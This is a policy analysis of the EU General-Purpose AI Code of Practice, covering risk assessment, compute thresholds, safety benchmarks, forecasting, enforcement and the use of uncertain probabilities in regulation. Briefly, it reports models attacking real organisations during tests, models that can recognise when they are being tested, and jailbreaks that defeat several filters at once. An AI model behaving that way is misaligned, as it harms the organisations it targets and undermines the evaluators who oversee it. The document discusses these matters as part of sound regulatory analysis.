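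If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then to repeat the assessment. The same test applies to continuing development and to the developer's own use of the model. When the developer goes ahead, it must justify the decision in detail in the Model Report and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, it might say it would withdraw the model if someone found a reliable way around its filters. The AI Office could later hold the developer to that condition without the two having to agree on a probability.

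The developer sets the tiers, commissions most of the tests and profits from the release. Commitment 8 partly guards against this conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that the developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. These rules are sensible, but the people responsible may all still work for the developer.

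### Comparisons with other models

A developer can save work by comparing a new model with an older one. For example, it doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also know the older model well, which in practice usually means it built both.

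The older model should normally have had a full assessment, but a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore count as safe by comparison with one that never had a full assessment. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or to assess the new model fully.

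A more contentious comparison is with a competitor's model. Some developers' frameworks include marginal-risk clauses, which let the developer relax its own rules if a competitor has already released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The reasoning is that anyone who wants to do harm can already use the competitor's model, so another dangerous model adds little risk.

Suppose the annual chance of a large cyber-attack is 1 per cent without advanced models and rises to 5 per cent when a competitor releases an unsafe one. If a second developer's model would raise it to 5.5 per cent, that developer can truthfully say its model adds only half a percentage point. But if five developers reason this way and each adds half a point, the risk rises to 7.5 per cent. If the competitor then withdrew its model or improved its safeguards, the other developers' models would account for most of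 the added risk.

At the July meeting, the AI Office said that developers could rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. According to Maiziere, it also wanted safeguards on evidence and procedure. Two CADE accounts differ on what the clauses allow. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says they let a developer advance its model's capabilities in response to competitors, while *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* says they let it change its approach to safety. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

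OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives an example of such conditions. OpenAI could reduce its safeguards only after confirming that a competitor had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The condition on overall risk is the most important and the hardest to check, because it depends on the kind of probability estimate that the framework otherwise avoids.

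### What developers' frameworks contain

Most published frameworks set capability thresholds but not risk thresholds. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. A risk threshold would instead limit the harm, for example by requiring that the annual chance of a cyber-attack causing more than €1 billion in damage stay below one in 1,000.

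Developers have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does but can't observe the attackers and victims who also affect the risk. However, the same capability can carry very different risks. If one developer offers a skilled hacking model to 1,000 vetted security firms and another lets anyone download a model with the same test scores, both models are in the same capability tier. Developers then have to account for the difference in risk elsewhere in the assessment, usually through the choice of safeguards.

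In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

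The gap between 18 and 52 per cent is the most useful result. Companies could close it without new research, because at least one of them already follows each of the practices. No company had adequately documented the measures that make up the remaining 48 percentage points. Quantitative limits on acceptable risk were among the most common omissions.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. SaferAI favours numerical risk management, so its criteria reward it even though the Code leaves it optional. Many of the frameworks were also based on voluntary promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, before the Code existed. Scoring a document can also miss good practice that a company never wrote down, or give credit for promises it doesn't keep.

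Later documents may be better. In February 2026, Christoph expected companies to start preparing the first Model Reports that spring (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). In July, OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Outsiders will find it hard to check how much has changed, because developers send full Model Reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

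*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as basically the same as system cards. If that is right, they will contain many test results and few estimates of how likely harm is.

### What "state of the art" means

Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to test a model and to model and estimate its risks. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available. Neither definition names a method, so two developers could use very different ones and both claim to meet the standard.

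*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final text contains less detail on risk assessment frameworks than earlier drafts and gives more weight to general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. That market has perhaps 5 to 15 companies, and they could settle on whatever they find convenient. The Code's reference to the forefront of research offers some protection, since a better method developed at a university would count even if no company used it.

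The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that unclear duties under the Act could leave developers unsure whether they comply and regulators unsure whether developers' safety practices are adequate. The Code reduces this uncertainty by listing the steps, but what each step requires is still unclear.

The main defence for not prescribing specific tests in the Code is that methods are still changing. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* notes that evaluation research and monitoring practices are still developing, and recommends that later reviews of the Code add more detailed guidance. Recent cyber tests support this view. If the Code had required AISI's 32-step simulated attack, that test would already need replacing, because the strongest models can complete it, so it no longer separates them well.

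This defence is much stronger for tests than for estimates. Tests go out of date when models improve, but it will still be necessary to know roughly what a developer means by "unlikely". The Code could let developers choose any method and any words for likelihood, and still require them to give a probability range for each word, such as 1 to 10 per cent a year. Christoph similarly argues that evaluations and reports should be specified clearly enough for a regulator in another country to interpret.

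The AI Office can already ask for such ranges without a revision of the Code. Developers who rely on a state-of-the-art method must keep a justification for choosing it and provide it on request, so an official can ask why a developer chose a verbal scale and what probabilities its words stand for.

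## How risk judgements shape the Commission's own decisions

The European Commission has to make its own judgements about systemic risk when it decides which risks the Code should name, which models the strictest duties cover, when to expect more dangerous models and when to intervene. It rarely has usable probabilities for these decisions, so it relies on things that are easier to observe, such as the computing power used to train a model or past incidents.

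### Which risks to name

The independent experts who drafted the Code named six risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and five in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft named four, according to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), and the final Code kept the same four.

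| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft and final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named |
| Manipulation | Named, including loss of trust in the media | Named, but tied to advanced capabilities | Named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, excluding deliberate misuse | Not named |
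| Automated AI research | Named | An example under loss of oversight | Not named |

The drafters could easily justify dropping automated AI research from the list. It could make dangerous models arrive sooner, but it isn't a harm in itself, and they wanted to keep capabilities separate from risks. Discrimination is a harm, so they needed a stronger reason to leave it out.

Some of the considerations given for the second draft's list came from the Act's definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, much as in the final Code. Three were practical: major international reports recognise the risk, a model's developer can assess it, and existing work shows that at least part of it can be tested. None of these concerns how likely the harm is, although the draft said to interpret the list in light of probability and severity. Recognition in international reports shows that experts take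 a risk seriously, but these reports probably draw on much the same literature, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Discrimination most likely disappeared because the legal definition is linked to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models discriminate too. The practical considerations can't explain the change, because researchers have tested models for bias for years.

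People who wanted a focus on extreme risks rely on that definition. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, the chairs of the drafting group urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They base their case for plausibility on tests of what models can do, trends in research and adoption, and the precautionary principle, since waiting for an AI-assisted epidemic to happen would defeat the purpose. Another, more practical argument is that EU equality law and the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, already cover much discrimination.

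The other side wanted equal weight for fundamental rights and social harms. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the third draft made it optional to assess many of these risks. Hacker and colleagues make the academic case, arguing that if one leading language model is biased, the same errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, and no single employer or bank can see the whole pattern. Their evidence is largely of harms that have already happened, such as the large-scale production of intimate images of people without their consent by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

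There is strong evidence that AI systems discriminate, but much less on whether the most advanced models make discrimination worse, which is the test in the definition of systemic risk. Extreme risks are more clearly linked to advanced capabilities, but the probability of harm is no clearer. Suppose a biased model screens 10 million job applications a year and wrongly rejects one in 200, so that about 50,000 people almost certainly lose a fair chance. Suppose another model adds a one in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Better estimates would not settle which deserves more attention, because the disagreement is partly about values.

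Manipulation is the weakest inclusion in the final list. Hacker and colleagues doubt that it is any more specific to frontier models than discrimination is. The persuasion experiments partly support this doubt, since much of the AI's advantage came from writing a lot of text quickly, which cheaper models can also do. If specificity was the test, the drafters seem to have applied it more strictly to discrimination than to manipulation.

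The list may change. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might fit better in the Office's own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk also binds developers who don't sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance between reviews.

### Which models to cover

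Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has the extra duties if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* sets the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times lower.

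A common approximation for training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and is over it, although the two models would be nearly identical.

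Any threshold has this problem, and compute has advantages. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a model can't distort it by performing badly on purpose. But compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and greater capability may make it more dangerous.

Both links are getting weaker. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same performance (an invented rate), a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 2.2 × 10²⁴. The later model would fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule, because the most advanced models may have improved by then, in which case the Act's definition would no longer cover those abilities anyway. The threshold also excludes the computing power that a model uses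 after training, which made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests.

The threshold also catches too many models. The chairs, who had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, warned that hundreds of models may cross it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold can miss a small model built into critical infrastructure while covering a huge model that hardly anyone uses.

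The Commission can correct for this by designating a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some criteria concern the model's size, such as its parameters, training data and compute. Others concern its abilities, including the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its access to tools. The rest concern its reach, including the number of end users and its impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

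The designation criteria identify models whose chance of causing harm is worth estimating, but they do not estimate it. Rough indicators are reasonable for this purpose, provided that nobody treats designation as proof that a model is dangerous or the lack of it as proof that a model is safe.

### Reach and safety benchmarks as alternatives

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, asked 15 outside experts for better criteria between September 2024 and June 2025. They produced six studies, which do not represent the Commission's position. Three of the studies, on capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach, together form a three-part recommendation.

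Vanschoren wrote the study on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces dangerous output or behaves harmfully. He argues that a model can score below the most advanced models on general tests and still help with a cyber-attack, and that a very capable model does not necessarily pose a high risk. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capabilities with harmful tendencies.

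His study doesn't fully settle how to combine the two triggers. Suppose that 20 models pass the capability trigger, 30 show harmful tendencies and eight do both. The Commission would cover eight models if it required both triggers, and 42 if either were enough. Requiring both would also exclude a highly capable model that behaved well in tests, which is risky because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

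To save money, Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers. Every model would undergo cheap capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceed a minimum level, show warning signs, or are meant for sensitive uses such as medicine would go on to expensive tests for particular risks. This is sensible budgeting, but it partly undercuts his own argument, because a model that is weak in general but gives good advice on pathogens might never undergo the test that would reveal it.

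Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests themselves are another obstacle. A survey he cites found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover very narrow topics, and many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity has fairly mature tests, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. His main example for loss of control is METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, which tests an ability but not whether a model would resist its operators. On AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 hazards, many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. A regulator would have to decide what failure rate is too high, and Vanschoren leaves such thresholds to an expert group. He also suggests updating the tests about every six months.

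A model with harmful tendencies but ordinary abilities is also hard to fit into a legal definition that requires high-impact capabilities. The Commission might still be able to designate it under Article 51, which covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models.

Reach, the subject of the companion study *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, has a firmer basis in the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk mentions it. The EU already uses reach for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act.

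How well a model's reach indicates its risk depends on the type of harm. If a flaw hurts one user in 100,000, a model with 50 million users harms 500 people and a model with 2,000 users probably harms nobody. But one capable attacker could be enough to cause an epidemic, and that attacker may be among the 2,000 users. Reach also becomes known only after release, and it is hard to measure for open-weight models. Wide reach would be a good additional reason to designate a model, but exempting a model because it has few users would be hard to justify.

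### When to expect higher risk

The Commission also needs advance warning of riskier models, because hiring specialists and preparing tests takes time. Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code provides some. For each risk with defined tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If its best model is at tier 2 for cyber offence, for example, it might give a 10 per cent chance of reaching tier 3 by the end of 2026, 50 per cent by mid-2027 and 90 per cent by the end of 2028. The developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

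The first draft already called for "best effort" timelines. The final version adds that developers may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". At the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute presented, and participants discussed pooling developers' forecasts anonymously once or twice a year. The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. CADE's two accounts of the next meeting, in July, cover discussions of usage monitoring and competitors' models but do not mention forecasts.

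Such a pool of forecasts could be valuable because developers know their training plans and have results from models that nobody outside the company has seen. The Office could also learn whose forecasts to trust, because a forecast that a model will reach a certain tier by next summer can be scored fairly soon, unlike a forecast of a catastrophe by 2100. The chairs complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI development, and asked for a foresight unit.

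Developers also have an interest in the answer. They may name a later date to avoid questions about whether safeguards will be ready, or an earlier one to impress investors. Anonymity weakens both motives, though perhaps not by much in a group of around ten companies, where the others may guess who gave an unusual answer.

Pooling can also hide the most useful information. Suppose that each of five developers sees a 20 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is

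1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Now suppose that one developer says 80 per cent, perhaps because it has just seen the results of an unreleased model, and the other four say 5 per cent. The average is still 20 per cent and the median is only 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one gets there is about 84 per cent. A regulator preparing for the first dangerous model needs the earliest credible date, so neither the average nor the median is a suitable summary. In practice the chances are not independent, because developers copy one another's methods, but the average is still unsuitable.

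Each developer also sets its own tiers, so one company's tier 3 may be another's tier 2. An average date for "the next tier" would therefore combine dates for different events. Pooling these dates would require common milestones, such as a model completing a simulated attack against active defenders in half of all attempts.

Pooling could also become circular if developers adjust their estimates towards the pool and then contribute the adjusted figures to the next one. The group would seem to agree more each time without having learned anything. The forecasts could still all be wrong in the same direction, as forecasters have often been about AI progress.

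The AI Office could avoid most of the harm from pooling developers' forecasts by collecting each developer's forecast before showing it the others, keeping the individual answers, and publishing the whole spread, including the earliest date. It already receives developers' individual estimates in their frameworks, so pooling would do harm mainly if the pooled forecast replaced those estimates.

Even with a perfect forecast of when an AI capability will arrive, the Commission would still have to judge how likely harm becomes after that.

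### When to intervene

The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission's other powers form a rough ladder:

| Step | Grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | The Commission may investigate or designate the model |
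| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | The developer supplies documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission tests the model or appoints experts to do so |
| Safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | The Commission can ask for safeguards |

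Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These steps require only that the risk be plausible, not that it have a numerical probability, but more intrusive measures need more evidence. This standard suits a risk such as cyber offence, where the panel could point to a test result and a known weakness in a network. A slow loss of trust in public institutions would be much harder to present as "concrete" and "identifiable", even if experts considered it more likely.

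The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mätzler also lists new sources of information that the Office has opened: a complaint tool, a channel for firms that build on the models, and a whistleblower tool, which the chairs had recommended.

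The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August, while a legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for all of them, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions the post in its report of the Commission's official confirmation on 1 September, but does not date the requests.

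One set of requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other with copyright and training data. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, Virkkunen says that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. Ten is within the range the chairs had in mind, so in practice the Commission seems to be concentrating on the most advanced models even though the compute threshold has not changed. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

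Press reports connect the requests with the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests. It made sense to start there because the incidents had shown that developers could lose track of their own models, and the Commission could ask what they had changed without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a regulator that waits for incidents will tend to act first on risks that cause them early and often. Virkkunen ranks the risks in the same order in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), placing present risks mainly in cybersecurity and treating biological weapons as a more serious possibility for the future. For biological weapons, the first clear incident could be the catastrophe, so the Commission will have to rely on tests, forecasts and the scientific panel to decide when to act.

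In the same interview, Virkkunen suggested that some warnings about human extinction may be marketing, and said that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a reasonable rule for products, but it gives developers a reason to describe their risks more mildly, and the Commission depends on those descriptions. Fines for misleading answers offer some protection when a company misreports a test result or hides an incident. They offer much less when it gives a low estimate of a risk's probability, because it is very difficult to prove that the company did not believe the estimate.

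## Whether uncertain probabilities should guide policy

Regulators must decide how much weight to give an estimate even when they cannot tell whether it is honest or roughly right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) recommends giving almost no weight to estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind academics and companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments relying on them, especially to justify burdensome restrictions such as limits on the release of open models.

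### Three ways to defend a number

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to supply them.

A forecaster can point to past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

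A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then indicate how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with a loss of control.

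Finally, a forecaster's good record is a reason to trust a new forecast only if the subjects are similar enough. If someone who has often predicted elections correctly announces that aliens will land within a year, their record is no reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good record on other subjects is also no reason to trust a forecast of extinction from AI. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters said.

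Another calculation concerns people who overestimate rare events. It compares an imaginary forecaster who knows every true probability with one who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an organiser would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

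These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1 per cent, and because the forecasters answer different questions, luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, somewhat more than 1,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Such a tournament would be very large but possible. It would show only who is good at forecasting other kinds of rare events, so the objection about aliens would still apply.

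Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to become an AI researcher or a forecaster. They accept that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but deliberately leave these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

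### How far the replies succeed

A common reply is that policymakers who refuse to estimate a probability still imply one through their decisions. Suppose a minister rejects a €1 billion safeguard that would certainly prevent a possible €1 trillion disaster. If the minister is comparing expected costs, this makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the minister rejected the safeguard because it had not been justified, just as a court can acquit a defendant without thinking them probably innocent. That is true of the minister's reasons, but they do not change the risk to the public.

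A commenter on the essay noticed a related problem. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it. The commenter agrees with the advice to prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wants them to also do good if the risk is high.

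Another reply is that some forecasts can be checked soon. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, in which a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus responds to the essay, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they accept forecasts of technical milestones and economic effects. Conditional forecasts can also test whether a capability is followed by harm. For example, a forecast that cybercrime losses will double within a year of a model completing a certain test can be checked against the test result and the losses. This does not check whether such losses would lead to a catastrophe, however, and the forecasts of biological risk showed that people may change their minds about a condition once it is met.

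The strongest reply is that a decision may not need a precise probability, as with the spare capacity for AI outages. A doctoral researcher makes this point in a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggesting that people first work out how high the risk would have to be to change their decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the three foundations exists for extinction, so a single figure such as 10 per cent can't justify an expensive restriction on its own. Their argument is weaker for some of the other harms in the Code of Practice, such as cyber intrusions, which happen often enough to collect statistics on. Narayanan and Kapoor also move too quickly from saying that nobody knows the number to saying that numbers should play no part. Their critics are right that officials have to choose anyway and that a rough range can sometimes be enough to decide. But the range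 usually comes from the same guesses as the single figure, so if experts say 0.01 to 1 per cent, the true probability may lie outside that range.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and would eliminate the risk of a disaster that would cost €1 trillion. Suppose also that the chance of the disaster over the next ten years is between 0.01 and 1 per cent. These figures are invented.

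The simplest rule is to compare expected costs. At 0.01 per cent, the expected harm is €100 million, so the safeguard costs ten times what it saves. At 1 per cent, the expected harm is €10 billion, and the safeguard saves ten times what it costs. It breaks even when

probability × share of the risk removed × €1 trillion = €1 billion

which is at 0.1 per cent if the safeguard removes the whole risk, 0.2 per cent if it removes half, and 1 per cent if it removes a tenth. A regulator therefore needs to know how well the safeguard works just as much as it needs to know the size of the risk.

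Since 0.1 per cent lies inside the range, the official has to judge which end is more believable, but only roughly. If the only possibilities are 0.01 and 1 per cent, the safeguard is worth buying when there is more than a one in 11 chance that the higher figure is right. An official who is 80 per cent sure that the higher figure is wrong should therefore still buy it.

A worst-case rule compares only the worst outcomes, however unlikely they are. The worst outcome is a €1 billion bill with the safeguard and a €1 trillion loss without it, so the rule favours buying the safeguard, and would do so even at a price of €900 billion. The rule also gives a strange result if the safeguard removes only half of the risk. The disaster is then possible either way, and the worst outcome is €1 billion more expensive with the safeguard, so the rule is against buying it. A more sensible version compares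 expected costs using the highest probability of disaster in the range, 1 per cent. Under this version, a complete safeguard is worth up to €10 billion.

The rule of minimising regret looks at how much worse each choice could turn out to be than the best one available:

| | If the chance is 0.01% | If the chance is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | €0.9bn | €0 | €0.9bn |
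| Don't buy it | €0 | €9bn | €9bn |

Buying it when the risk is low wastes €0.9 billion, while not buying it when the risk is high adds €9 billion to the expected cost. Under the rule, buying is therefore the better choice, and would be at any price up to €5.05 billion.

The official could also pay for research first. Suppose both ends of the range seem equally likely and a study would reveal which is right. If the answer came immediately, the official would buy the safeguard only in the high-risk case. The average cost would fall from €1 billion to €550 million, so the study would be worth up to €450 million.

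But waiting for the study adds to the expected cost. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years and the study takes six months, going without protection for that time adds an expected €500 million in the high-risk case. The average cost rises to €800 million, so the study is worth at most €200 million. If the study takes a year, the average cost is €1.05 billion before paying for the research, and buying the safeguard at once is better. When an official can rent a safeguard for, say, €100 million a year, it makes sense to start the safeguard and the study together and drop the safeguard if the risk turns out to be low.

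All the rules favour the €1 billion safeguard unless research is quick and cheap. The case is stronger for a complete safeguard costing less than €100 million, which pays for itself even at the lowest probability in the range. Above €10 billion, only the crude worst-case rule would justify buying it. Between €100 million and €10 billion, the decision depends on the probability, so better estimates could change it.

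Policymakers can therefore use the range to rank many safeguards without settling on a single probability. If two safeguards remove the same risk, the one that costs half as much is better at every probability. A safeguard that also prevents enough ordinary cybercrime to cover its cost is worth adopting at every probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of this kind. But a government that adopted only such policies would reject the €1 billion safeguard even if the risk were 0.5 per cent and the expected saving €5 billion.

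The example assumes that the size of the disaster is known. If the harm has a heavy tail, its average may be impossible to estimate reliably, and the break-even point becomes as uncertain as the probability.

### Limits fixed in advance

In many industries, regulators set a limit on risk beforehand instead of calculating costs and benefits for each decision. The best-known example is American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

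Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, but they also think the capability thresholds most developers use need some basis. They propose that a company, or ideally a regulator, first state how much risk is acceptable. The company then uses a causal model to find the capabilities at which an AI model would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. When it decides about a particular model, it relies mainly on those capability thresholds.

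In an invented example, the limit is that a new model must not raise the annual chance of a cyber-attack with over €1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fifty criminal groups would each try such an attack once a year. If the model gives each attempt a one in 100,000 chance of success, it adds 0.05 percentage points and is within the limit. If it gives each attempt a one in 10,000 chance, it adds 0.5 points and exceeds the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be set where each attempt has a one in 50,000 chance of success. A more capable model could still be acceptable if filters stopped nine in ten attempts.

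The advantage is that people make the difficult judgement before a finished model and its expected revenue give them a reason to call the risk acceptable. Using the same limit for cyber-attacks and biological weapons would also show whether a company was much stricter about one than the other. But the uncertainty remains. If there are 500 criminal groups instead of 50, the first model in the example adds 0.5 percentage points and also exceeds the limit. Testers would not discover this by running the capability test, because the mistake is in the threshold.

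Koessler and colleagues know this, so they want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a threshold that looks too lax by its own estimates if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability were very beneficial. That flexibility is understandable, but it lets a company ignore any estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk limit could at least oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to commission further tests. They also propose giving different steps of an attack to different assessors, so that nobody can easily adjust an estimate to produce the desired total.

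### Can AI estimates be tested against a limit?

Aircraft engineers rely on redundancy to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours. By the formula for quiet years, ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft can fly with any one of them, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system long enough to check its rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, and they work hard to find faults that could disable all three together.

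Three filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss only one in a billion if they failed independently. But a single jailbreak may get past all three, and attackers look for such jailbreaks. If there is even a one in 100 chance that one exists, a developer cannot use the one in a billion figure as an estimate of the risk.

Precision matters less when the limit is far from the estimate. If experts put a risk between 0.01 and 1 per cent a year, it is below a limit of 5 per cent and above a limit of one in a million, whichever expert is right. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the risk is below it.

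Risk limits borrowed from other industries would mostly be far lower than current estimates of AI risk. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents falls with the square of the death toll. It is one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000, so the same formula gives one in ten trillion for 100,000. The biosecurity specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that certain LLM abilities would add about 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that large. Even if their estimate were ten billion times too high, the true figure would exceed the Dutch limit. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Dutch rule concerns nuclear installations and the estimate covers all LLMs and their users. Still, a regulator that copied the rule would in effect ban the models. A limit that permits some of them would probably have to lie within the range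 on which experts disagree, where their estimates are least useful.

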